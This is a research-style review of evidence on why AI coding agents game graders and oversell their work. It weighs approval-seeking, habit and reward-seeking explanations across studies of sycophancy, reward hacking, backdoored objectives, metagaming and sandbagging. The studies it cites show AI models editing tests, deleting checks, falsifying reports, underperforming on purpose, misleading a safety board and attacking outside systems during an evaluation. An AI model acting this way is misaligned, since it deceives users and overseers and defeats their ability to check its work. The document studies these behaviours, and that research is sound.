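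The measurements support the premise that post-training as a whole makes models defer to the person they are talking to, and that preference training only sometimes strengthens this tendency. Sycophancy could still lead to approval-seeking, but preference training can no longer be treated as the only source of the sycophancy.

### Pursuit of approval or agreeable habits

To tell whether a model pursues approval or merely repeats a habit, researchers can look at ways of pleasing the evaluator that training never rewarded. A model that pursues approval would adopt them once it learned that they please, but a habit would not extend to them.

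The best evidence that training can produce something broader than habit comes from a model organism. Sam Marks and colleagues (2025) built it for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which four teams tried to discover what a model was secretly trained to do. The model learned of 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. The researchers trained it to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five.

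In their open replication, Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on invented documents that described all the errors. They then generated several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and counted how many errors each answer exploited. After removing every example where one of the five held-out errors applied, they used preference training to favor the two answers that exploited the most errors over the two that exploited the fewest. Finally, they trained the model to hide what it was doing. On test questions for each error, the preference stage increased exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-out errors.

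When Sheshadri and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained errors more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filtering left in some answers that could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and that imitating these taught the model not to exploit such errors. Preference training would be less affected, because it learns from the difference between better and worse answers. If the contrast between the two methods is real, it is somewhat at odds with the findings of Yang and colleagues, because supervised fine-tuning seems to install most ordinary sycophancy but would be the stage least likely to teach a general pursuit of approval.

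The model's activations offer weak evidence of a common mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that became active when the model quoted country populations unnecessarily, recommended films or urged users to vote, all of which were supposed errors. The same feature was active on the documents that described the errors. The evidence is weak because the feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text.

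Ordinary sycophancy may not work this way. The researchers gave the model an explicit list of what reward models like, including the five held-out items. They also produced many of the training answers by telling the model to maximize its reward-model score and writing the start of its reasoning as a plan to exploit the errors. Ordinary preference training does neither. A model that never saw the list would have to infer what its evaluators like from the scores alone.

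Some evidence from research on ordinary sycophancy points to habit, or to something even simpler. Yao and colleagues used a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B," which endorses nothing. It moved the models toward B 50–100% as much as a statement that a professor had said the answer was B. Much of the shift in such tests therefore comes from seeing a letter mentioned, which has nothing to do with approval. The behavior in conversation looks more social. After the user replied with "I think the answer is B," most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance with the user's disagreement, since a model weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less often. The exception was Qwen2.5 Instruct, which resisted much more when it was confident. Such compliance fits approval-seeking, but it also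 fits a reinforced routine of agreeing whenever a user objects.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) raise a different objection in *Gotta Catch them all*, arguing that the underlying tendency in a preference-trained model is to avoid conflict, not to seek approval. Borrowing from personality psychology, they divide sycophancy into agreement out of warmth, flattery in pursuit of social reward (ingratiation), and agreement to avoid the risk of a dispute.

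They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and presented each one to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it in four versions. Three began with a prompt that assigned the model a persona matching one of the modes, and the fourth was neutral. The situation stayed the same, so any difference in the activations came from the persona. A language-model judge identified the condition from the text only 57.8 percent of the time, but a simple classifier separated the modes perfectly using the activations from layer 14 onward.

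Jain and colleagues then asked which mode the neutral version resembled most. In the activations at layer 18, 84.7 percent of its nearest neighbors were conflict-avoidant and 6.8 percent were ingratiating. In the text, by contrast, 54.2 percent of the neutral answers were closest to ingratiation and 20.8 percent to conflict avoidance. They conclude that Gemma processes social pressure in a conflict-avoidant way but expresses the result in a sociable style.

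The conclusion goes further than the design allows. Jain and colleagues compared the neutral version with only three modes, so one of them had to come out nearest, even if none described the model well. A prompt that asks for cautious, hedged deference probably changes the model less than one that asks for enthusiastic flattery, which alone might explain the result. They also tested one model at one stage of training, so they can't show that preference training produced the pattern. They acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the wording of the situations and that the modes are convenient labels, not psychological states. They did check that the modes were not purely an effect of the persona prompts. When the pressure came only from the situation, a classifier still separated the modes with 96.7 percent accuracy.

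Even if Gemma is conflict-avoidant, the result weakens the approval explanation less than its wording suggests. A model that agrees because it expects disagreement to displease the user is still acting on a belief about the user's judgment, so it meets the counterfactual definition of approval-seeking. Avoiding disapproval and pursuing praise would produce different faults, though. A model that avoids disapproval would hide a deleted test and not mention a doubtful design decision, while one that pursues praise would also volunteer compliments and inflate good results. Conflict avoidance easily explains omissions in an agent's report, but it does not as easily explain a cheerful claim of success when a plain "done" would have avoided any argument.

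### From conversation to agentic work

The third premise is that a disposition learned in conversation still operates when the model is editing files and running tests. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, 2024) examined this question by following models step by step from flattery to reward tampering, or interference with the process that computes the score. Jain and colleagues cite it as placing sycophancy on a wider spectrum of reward-driven misbehavior.

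A model's progression from flattery to tampering would show that one kind of exploit can lead to another, but it is doubtful evidence that the model seeks approval. A user who enjoys flattery has no reason to enjoy seeing the model tamper with its score. Both acts raise the reward, so a model that moves from one to the other looks more like a reward-seeker than an approval-seeker. The tampering would support the approval explanation only if it depended on whether the model expected someone to approve of the result.

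Other evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as coding agents do. Reasoning might reduce sycophancy by making the model check the facts, or it might give the model more room to justify the answer the user wants. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning in six models, using about 3,100 questions with correct answers and a similar number of subjective ones. The prompts included either a mild suggestion from the user or one attributed to a Stanford professor.

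Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When Qwen-2.5-7B had answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the professor's wrong answer 84 percent of the time without written reasoning and 21 percent with it. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only one of the six models trained as a reasoning model, switched to the user's wrong suggestion 5.5 percent of the time without written reasoning and 1.3 percent with it. On questions with correct answers, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate roughly doubled with reasoning, from 8 to 17 percent.

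Reasoning could make any remaining sycophancy harder to see. Feng and colleagues found chains of thought that reached the user's preferred answer through calculation errors, invented facts, logical inconsistencies or, on subjective questions, one-sided arguments. In the three open models they examined internally, the leaning toward the user's answer could shift during reasoning. The length, sentence structure and tone of the reasoning changed little, so a reader who skimmed it would have few clues to the sycophancy. This resembles the coding agent that described a deleted integration test as a small loss and then reported success, although nobody has shown that the same process causes both.

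Newer models still give in to pressure from users. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested five models that reason about images as well as text. The researchers drew 462 questions from four sets, covering clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model could answer correctly on its own, then had a user assert a wrong answer. Averaged over five kinds of pressure in a single message, the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer ranged from 17 percent for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 60 percent for Mistral-Small-4. When the pressure came in a second message, after the model had answered, the rate rose from 40 to 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 37 to 11 percent for Grok-4.2-Reasoning.

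Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning drives the answer. In cases from the mathematics set where the model had given in to pressure, they replaced its reasoning with what it had written before the pressure and let it answer again. It returned to the correct answer in 79.2 percent of them. So in these cases the pressure changed the answer mostly by changing the reasoning. The rates deserve some caution because three of the five models under test were also among the language models that labeled the answers.

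One of their results is hard to reconcile with a model that tracks how much the user cares. Flatly asserting the wrong answer had the strongest effect, averaging 58 percent in a single message, while asserting it with expressed confidence had one of the weakest effects for most models. A model trying to avoid displeasing the user should contradict a confident user less often than one who simply states the answer. A flat assertion may look more like a fact supplied with the question, in which case the model is believing the user rather than trying to please them. Yao and colleagues found that stronger wording from the user moved their models more, so the effect of confidence may depend on the model and the phrasing.

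This evidence all comes from question answering. It shows that sycophancy persists in models that reason, as the third premise requires, but not that sycophancy causes the faults seen in coding agents. The two settings differ greatly. In the tests, the user states a belief and the model can please them by agreeing. But a user who asks an agent to repair a function has usually stated no belief, so the agent must work out what would please them.

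If one disposition lies behind both kinds of behavior, models that give way more often in conversation should also oversell their work more often, other things being equal. Training that reduces one fault should also reduce the other, even if it never touches the other setting. Neither prediction can be tested with the available figures, because different groups tested different models. One rough comparison suggests otherwise. Feng and colleagues found o3-mini to be the least sycophantic of their models on questions with correct answers, yet a checkpoint of the related model o3 gave the grader an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. Because these are different models and one was still in training, this is only a hint that a model can defer to graders without deferring much to users.

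Training on scored tasks may also increase sycophancy. OLMo 3's agreement with user opinions rose by 11.7 points during such training. If that result holds up in other models, some of the sycophancy in reasoning models would come from the training that teaches them to solve problems, and should not be treated as a cause that was already present when that training began.

### From people to automated graders

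The fourth premise has the least support. At first it seems to need little, because the reward model used in RLHF is itself an automated grader, so the model's agreeable behavior was always a response to automated scores.

But the reward model never appears in the conversation. The language model sees a user's question, and perhaps the user's opinion, and the answers that score well are often ones that would please that user. So the model has many opportunities to learn to please a visible person but few to learn to please an unseen scorer. When the same model later trains on coding tasks, it may see a problem description and some test files, but no one to please. For the disposition to please to carry over, the model has to represent the grader as something whose judgment matters in the way the user's did.

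Sheshadri and colleagues ran a small test of this in their replication. They showed the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as for bullet points. The article attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. This comes close to the counterfactual definition, because only the identity of the evaluator changes.

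In the Llama model, training on reward-model errors only slightly increased how often it followed the reward model's new preference over those of other evaluators, and the margins of error largely overlapped. In the earlier Claude Haiku version, the difference grew by 11 percentage points during training. Even the larger effect is not evidence that sycophancy spreads from people to machines, because the training concerned reward models from the start. It shows that a model can come to favor one evaluator's tastes over another's, which is necessary for the premise but far from sufficient.

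Højmark and colleagues found that o3's behavior became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader during training, but this increase does not show whether earlier sycophancy caused it. They also found that models trained to reward-hack became much more sensitive to such beliefs, so training on exploitable scores may be enough to produce this sensitivity.

An apparent transfer from human raters to a model grader could also have a simpler explanation. Language models that grade with a rubric may favor some of the same qualities as human raters, such as confidence and good organization in a report. If so, a style that pleased raters would still score well with the new grader, and training would keep reinforcing it. The model would behave the same way toward people and machines without having any representation of either. To distinguish this from approval-seeking, an experimenter would need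 to use a grader whose preferences differ from people's and tell the model about the difference.

### Models without preference training

If models that never had preference training cheat in the same way, sycophancy training is not necessary. In theory, it is almost certainly not needed for the cheating itself, because the update rule reinforces a successful test edit whatever the model's history. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about verifiable rewards. When a program's score favors the wrong behavior, they attribute this to a badly specified program rather than to raters' preferences.

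One experiment comes close to testing this. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small models from late 2024. The researchers chose models released before verifiable-reward training became standard so that any reward hacking had to arise from the experiment itself. Hacking did arise, so earlier verifiable-reward training is not required. However, both models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether earlier training to please people is required. The models that Redwood Research trained to modify test files leave the same question open.

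A direct test would start with two copies of one pretrained model. One would get only supervised fine-tuning, and the other would also get preference training. Both would then train on the same coding tasks with the same exploitable tests. If both copies cheated and oversold their work at similar rates, preference training would not be needed for the behavior. If one copy changed its behavior more than the other when told who would read its report, that would bear more directly on approval-seeking, even if both cheated at the same rate. Checkpoints from each stage and post-training recipes are public for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so outside researchers could run a version of this experiment.

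Supervised fine-tuning complicates the comparison. If the example answers come from a commercial model that has learned to please its raters, the copy without preference training would pick up some of that behavior by imitation. A clean test would need examples written by people or by a model with no preference training. Even those examples might not be neutral if Byrnes is right that language models pick up approval-seeking by imitating people.

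## Approval-seeking compared with learned exploit habits

A model can follow a learned exploit habit without any notion of an evaluator, while approval-seeking requires it to have some idea of who will judge the work and to act on that idea. Evidence that a model thinks about its evaluators therefore suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation, but only if the thinking affects what the model does. Researchers have plenty of evidence that reasoning models think about graders, but much less that this thinking drives their actions.

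### What reasoning models write about graders

Most of the written evidence comes from checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues gave two of these checkpoints tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of the transcripts and finished with an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, they took such an action without mentioning a grader, which could be habit or an unspoken belief. Because the tests invited this behavior, the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

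Habit does not explain well what the model did in one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out. The model's workspace contained a hidden grading file that checked the code for a particular string-parsing pattern. The model added this pattern to its program, although the pattern had nothing to do with the task. Looking for a grading file could be a routine, much like the searches for leaked answers that Gui observed, but a routine could not have supplied the specific pattern to add.

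Schoen and Nitishinskaya, in their post on metagaming for OpenAI, traced how such reasoning grew over the same stage of o3's training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of transcripts in which the model remarked that it was taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training had included no alignment tasks. In one test, Log Falsification, the model has to decide whether to falsify readings that exceed a limit. Metagaming rose steadily there while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase in that test can't be explained by later checkpoints thinking for longer and mentioning everything more often.

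The reasoning also depended on what the model stood to gain. In a test of sandbagging (failing on purpose), Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above a threshold. In a second version, the developer would not deploy it if it scored below the threshold. Talk of being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to fail, whereas a fixed verbal habit should have appeared in both.

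This reasoning also appeared outside staged dilemmas. In comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of its authors describes the model's reasoning on ordinary tasks, such as fixing bugs, as "often pretty similarly obsessed" with what the grader wants. A few environments produced almost none of this reasoning. In one set of about 100 tasks, the user expressly permitted something that would otherwise be risky, such as deleting a project. The model reasoned at length about grading in only one of them, a request for a convincing phishing email to use in a training course, where it was unclear whether a good assistant should comply. The author suggests informally that the model thinks about graders where doing so would have earned more reward in training on outcomes. A model that wanted to do the right thing but wasn't sure what that was might show the same pattern.

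Released models rarely reason about graders, or at least rarely write it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Zhang found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent of sessions, a rate roughly 200 times as high. The two samples cover different agents and use different criteria, but the gap is so wide that written reasoning about graders can accompany only a small part of everyday overselling. The rest involves beliefs that the models don't write down, beliefs about users, which don't count as metagaming, or no beliefs about an evaluator at all.

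Safety training makes it harder to interpret the absence of metagaming from a model's written reasoning. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, where the model could falsely claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in Log Falsification learned to act well for good reasons or to stop writing its reasons down.

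### Reward process sycophancy

In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested a method of training OpenAI's models not to scheme and found a behavior that looks even more like approval-seeking. They gave the reasoning model o4-mini this training, then trained a copy further on capabilities. On the sandbagging test, the model failed on purpose in 0 of 600 samples before the extra training and in 14 of 600 after it. If both versions were equally prone to sandbag, the chance of all 14 cases coming from the later one would be less than 1 in 10,000.

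The researchers built the test to see whether a model would underperform in order to be deployed. In many of the 14 cases, however, the model reasoned about the purpose of the evaluation, concluded that the developers wanted a low score, and gave them one. The researchers called this "reward process sycophancy," meaning that the model infers the evaluator's unstated criteria and acts to satisfy them. By a language model's classification of the transcripts, such reasoning was about 12 percentage points more common on the sandbagging test after the extra training. The average rise across all their tests was smaller but statistically significant.

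An exploit habit is a poor explanation of these cases. Training on correct answers penalizes wrong ones, so it should not have taught the model to answer wrongly on purpose. The model did so because of a mistaken belief about what the evaluators wanted. Approval-seeking and reward-seeking both predict this, since the model expected a low score to count as a pass. The evidence is also thin. The fourteen cases are 2.3 percent of the samples, and the researchers left the analysis out of their published paper because they had not had time to validate it properly.

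METR's findings on a much larger incident are similar. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. A habit of finding answer keys doesn't explain that interest, though METR's conclusion doesn't establish why the agents wanted to understand the scorer.

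### Grader awareness in a model's activations

If models can think about graders without writing it down, their activations may show signs of it. Anthropic examined the activations of two Claude models, and Højmark and colleagues summarize the results from the system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with each release. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in writing about what a grader probably checked and tailored its output to match. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads activations also found signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

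Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one kind of information in a model's activations, and found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from those that were hard to exploit. This distinction became clearer over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic then steered the model, shifting its activations along a chosen direction to suppress its representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

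The steering result is stronger evidence than any transcript because it involves an intervention. If Fable earned its reward only through competence and fixed routines, suppressing its representation of the grader should have barely reduced that reward. But the drop in reward has two other possible explanations. Steering can disrupt a model generally, and ruling this out would require a comparison with equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. Information about what a grader checks can also help a model do a task properly, just as a marking scheme reminds a student to show the working, so the lost reward may not have come from cheating. In the post that accompanies their paper, Højmark and colleagues treat Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

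In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, the blogger nostalgebraist discusses an experiment from the Fable system card in which steering changed the model's behavior toward a language-model judge. He thinks the steered model cared less about what the judge wanted, and was not seeking the judge's favor by different means, as it might have if it had learned that this judge dislikes flattery. By the counterfactual definition, approval-seeking requires the model to adjust in this way to what it believes the grader prefers. Steering shows that behavior depends on having an idea of the grader, but leaves open whether the model makes that adjustment.

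### Routines that ignore the evaluator

Nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by how a behavior responds to new evidence in the conversation. A reflex continues even when the evidence shows that it no longer serves its original purpose, while a pursuit adapts. If every practice environment in training had contained the same security flaw, a model that had acquired only the reflex would open each session with the same command and keep trying it after it failed on the user's computer. A model that pursued the score would look for whatever flaw the new machine had.

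He thinks that the faults users see every day are reflexes. His main example is the stock phrases that recent models overuse. Many people suspect that language-model judges rewarded these phrases across nearly all training tasks, in which case the model never had to work out what a particular judge liked. When a user tells Fable that the phrases annoy them, Fable agrees, accurately explains why, and keeps using them. He puts the overselling that Greenblatt described in the same category. He writes that it is easy to get Claude Opus to accept that the user wants it to stop overselling, but nearly impossible to get it to stop.

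These complaints are an informal version of the test that defines approval-seeking. The model's stated belief about the user's judgment changes but its behavior doesn't, so on this evidence the user's approval has little influence. This also fits Greenblatt's suspicion that most of what he saw comes from a mixture of reinforced tendencies. A defender of the approval explanation could reply that the model is trying to please the evaluator from its training, whose preferences stay the same whatever the user says. But if nothing in the conversation affects what this imagined evaluator prefers, the model would behave exactly as it would from habit, and the approval explanation would make no distinct predictions.

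The evidence for reflexes comes largely from personal experience, which varies. In a reply to the post, one commenter says that models often cheat in ordinary coding work. Nostalgebraist accepts this as compatible with his view because he expects behavior to depend on the kind of task. Another commenter quotes Greenblatt's remark that the AI is "much more responsive" when a human user even hints that something should be done, whereas a pure reflex would not respond to such hints. A third questions the distinction between reflex and reasoning, arguing that more varied training would tie each reflex to more features of the situation until the two became hard to tell apart.

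Højmark and colleagues suggest that the complexity of an exploit can help distinguish approval-seeking from a learned habit in individual cases. A model that devises a new exploit for each environment, and changes its approach when the first attempt fails, is more likely to have a concept of a grader than one that always skips difficult tests. By this standard, the edited test in the running example is weak evidence of approval-seeking, because changing an expected value from 40 to 38 is about the simplest exploit available to a coding agent.

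### Reasons that come after the choice

Supporters of the habit account can accept that models write about graders but deny that this writing causes the behavior. Training might determine the action first, and the model might then justify it in its chain of thought, for example by writing "the grader wants this." An experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of motivated reasoning.

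In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to write out its reasoning. In separate runs, they rewarded it for choosing a safe option over a gamble, choosing the gamble, taking a smaller payoff now, waiting for a larger one, or complying with harmful requests. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and they trained it toward the best-scoring answer and away from the worst. They then tested each model with a constitution in the prompt that required the opposite of what it had learned.

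The models followed the constitution less as training went on, and they reinterpreted its principles to fit their choices. One model, trained to prefer safe options, was given a principle to recommend whatever offered the highest potential reward. It chose the guaranteed option and argued that certainty was the highest reward. The model trained to gamble reinterpreted a principle that favored caution to justify the risky option. Each model gave its trained answer whichever principles it was given, so the principles can't have been the reason for the choice.

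Howe and Carroll asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average rating rose as obedience to the constitution fell, although the judge also seemed to flag some reasoning that had led to obedient answers. In a few cases, the reasoning persuaded a judge that an answer was correct when it plainly broke the constitution, even though the judge marked the same answer wrong when it saw the answer alone.

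None of these models cited a grader. They twisted a text in their prompts, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can detach stated reasons from real ones, but not that this happens when models talk about graders. The design also encouraged reasoning after the fact, because in all the runs except the one on harmful requests, models were prompted to give their preferred answer before going through the principles. The effect was weaker without that step but remained.

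In some transcripts from larger models, the reasoning about a grader does look like an excuse. A co-author of Højmark's study reports that models occasionally decide that a grader rewards breaking an explicit rule, even when this makes no sense and they have already correctly worked out how the task is graded. In Log Falsification, the model was told that its only goal was to keep a treatment plant running, which it could pursue only by deceiving someone. The o3 checkpoint considered possible reasons why anyone would want this, including that the scenario was meant to produce data for a deception detector.

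Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found a case in which the model's reasoning changed over training with little net change in its behavior. The model answers a private survey about upgrades it might want, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. As training went on, the model considered more ideas about who might be watching and what might earn reward. How often it misled the board fluctuated but ended close to where it had started. This is what one would expect if the reasoning were only commenting on a choice that training had already settled.

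But motivated reasoning can't explain all the talk about graders, because much of it accompanies acts that need no excuse. In one transcript, the user had forbidden the model to write code to help with its calculations, and the model decided to obey because whoever was monitoring the conversation would see the code run. The same co-author of Højmark's study reports that, by the end of training, reasoning about graders went with higher reward, including on tasks that involved no misbehavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments while metagaming grew, so there was little hacking to excuse.

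The rarity of hacking is also a problem for the habit account, because training can reinforce an exploit only when the model uses it and gets rewarded. If o3 seldom hacked successfully in this period, it probably came to think about graders more because doing so helped on honest work. That weakens the link between reasoning about evaluators and cheating, since a model can evidently think about its grader a great deal and hardly ever cheat.

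### Split personas

*RL creates split personas* presents another theory, which tries to explain why a model can behave ruthlessly in one setting and decently in another. It builds on the persona selection model, in which Anthropic researchers describe a language model as an actor that can play many characters, including the AI assistant. Training after pretraining strengthens and refines the assistant character. The post argues that heavy reinforcement learning then makes this character depend on context, so that in each setting the model adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there, along with that persona's tendencies and beliefs, such as the belief that it is in a simulated environment. The post presents no new experiments and describes the theory as far from proven.

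Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a result that fits this picture. Anthropic trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then took actions that it seemed to believe would earn a high reward on the current episode, even when they were harmful or clearly against the wishes of the user or developer. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded, or when the rewarded action was also the decent one. Similarly, Nostalgebraist says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR often caught cheating, does not cheat in his daily use.

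One theory, somewhere between habit and approval-seeking, is that a model could learn a whole test-taking persona as a routine and switch it on whenever a task looks like a test, without working out what the particular grader wants. Thoughts about the grader would then be part of the persona. It is hard to explain on this theory why such thoughts become more frequent during training. They may help the persona justify its hacks, but metagaming grew in o3 while hacking stayed rare, which counts against that explanation.

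One of the personas could also be one that tries to please the grader, in which case the theories don't compete. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might rely on rough rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. The coefficients in the equation that defines approval-seeking can therefore differ from one setting to another. A large coefficient for the grader on benchmark tasks would not show that the same model seeks anyone's approval when it reports to a user on a finished repair.

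### What reasoning about evaluators rules out

Together, the evidence rules out the strictest version of the habit explanation, in which the model has no internal representation of a grader, for o3, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 during their capability training. It also makes habit an unlikely explanation for acts whose details depended on a particular evaluator, such as inserting an irrelevant pattern that a hidden file checked for. Habit could still explain everyday faults. For example, the agent in Zhang's study that deleted an integration test wrote about how much of the program still worked, not about anyone who might judge the result.

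A model that clearly acts on its idea of a grader is not necessarily seeking approval. When the evaluator is the grader, the same behavior earns both approval and a high score, so a model seeking only approval and a model seeking only the score will both read the grading script, speculate about hidden tests and add the pattern the grader checks for.

The models' words don't distinguish approval-seeking from learned exploit habits. The o3 checkpoint used "reward," "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and in one transcript it wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation." That sounds like reward-seeking, but the researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, and one of them warns that the chains of thought are "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted.

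Models with different aims would also reason about graders. A model that wanted to avoid retraining would need to know what its overseers check. A model that wanted to follow the developer's intent might need to know this too, because a grading script is good evidence of that intent when the instructions are vague.

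## Approval-seeking compared with seeking apparent success

Seeking apparent success and seeking approval usually lead to the same report, because most evaluators like work that looks well done. The two motives can be distinguished when an evaluator has unusual preferences, or when the model treats two evaluators differently for the same work.

### Approval without correctness

An older experiment shows how closely approval and apparent success can be linked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, neither a reasoning model. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model built either from judgments of this task or from chatbot users' general preferences. The other model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded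 it if its program passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely improved. The last two columns show how often judges accepted a wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

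| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model's faulty programs often passed every test a judge wrote, although the model had never seen them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

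The experiment can't distinguish between the two motives. Nobody told the models who would judge them or what that person liked, so a persuasive style learned by reinforcement would produce the same results as a desire for approval.

The result is also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage. They fixed both faults in the setting with the general reward model, and also switched to a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original setup.

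Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. The original team replied that limited information is realistic, since hurried human judges can't check a long text either. Even so, the numbers are better evidence of what people will accept than of what ordinary preference training produces.

### What Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Evidence from more recent models comes mainly from Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research. It describes his own experience as an expert user, influenced by what other users told him. His usage was unusual partly because he often ran the models for long periods without supervision. He also admits to "doing some psychologizing."

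On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of the work and then said it had finished. It tended to skip harder parts whose absence a reader wouldn't notice at a glance. Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded silently leaving out parts that might visibly fail. Approval seeking and seeking apparent success both predict this behavior, because an evaluator who doesn't notice a gap won't disapprove of it.

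The final reports fit the apparent-success explanation slightly better. They often contained long lists of everything the model had done, sometimes with check marks, which gave Greenblatt little information but made the job look complete. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a project to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the model's report described the unchanged code as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. A model that cared what Greenblatt would think after the first few minutes would have expected him to find out, as he did with a quick check. But an approval-seeker that cared only about his first reaction would have written the same report.

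Another case is clearer evidence against approval-seeking toward the user. Greenblatt had several agents work on the same problem in parallel, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One agent had blatantly cheated to get a better result. The merging model knew this and said so as soon as he asked, but it didn't flag the cheating in its summary. He would have wanted to know, and the warning would have exposed another agent's misconduct rather than its own. Seeking apparent success would explain the omission if the model wanted the merged project to look good, but so would a habit of writing upbeat summaries.

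The post's best evidence for approval-seeking is how Opus responded to criticism. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model often called it future work or a documented limitation, or blamed time constraints that didn't exist. It was much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something should be done. The gap was the same in both cases, so a model concerned only with how finished the work looked should have treated the two critics alike.

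However, Greenblatt also reports that these excuses often worked on AI reviewers. An apparent-success-seeker may have learned that an excuse makes work look finished to an AI reviewer but not to a person. A model trained to follow its user's instructions would also give a user's hint more weight than a comment from another program, even if it didn't care about anyone's approval. A better comparison would use a person and an AI reviewer who make identical comments and are equally easy to fool.

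### Admitting it when asked

When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically said immediately that it hadn't. In a similar case, an AI used an existing script to set up new machines for him. The script printed errors, but the AI reported that the task was done. When he found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the AI turned out to have known that the script had failed.

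When a user asks whether work is complete, approval-seeking predicts that a model will admit to unfinished work only if it expects the user to check and to mind a lie more than the unfinished work. The user usually hopes the work is complete, so a model eager to please would otherwise be tempted to say yes. The admission could still be read as deference, because the question suggests doubt and the user may be pleased to hear that the doubt was justified.

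A short-sighted apparent-success-seeker might also make this admission. If a grader in training reads one final report and the episode then ends, reward never depends on the answer to a follow-up question, so the model would learn to write a convincing report but not to defend it. This explanation fits the evidence slightly better, although a model that wanted its work to look good at every stage would have kept evading.

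It's also possible that the model wasn't pretending. Greenblatt suspects that most of the overselling comes from "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning. If so, a direct question might prompt the model to look at its work again and answer honestly. He notes that the quick admission could instead mean that the model knew at some level that it hadn't finished.

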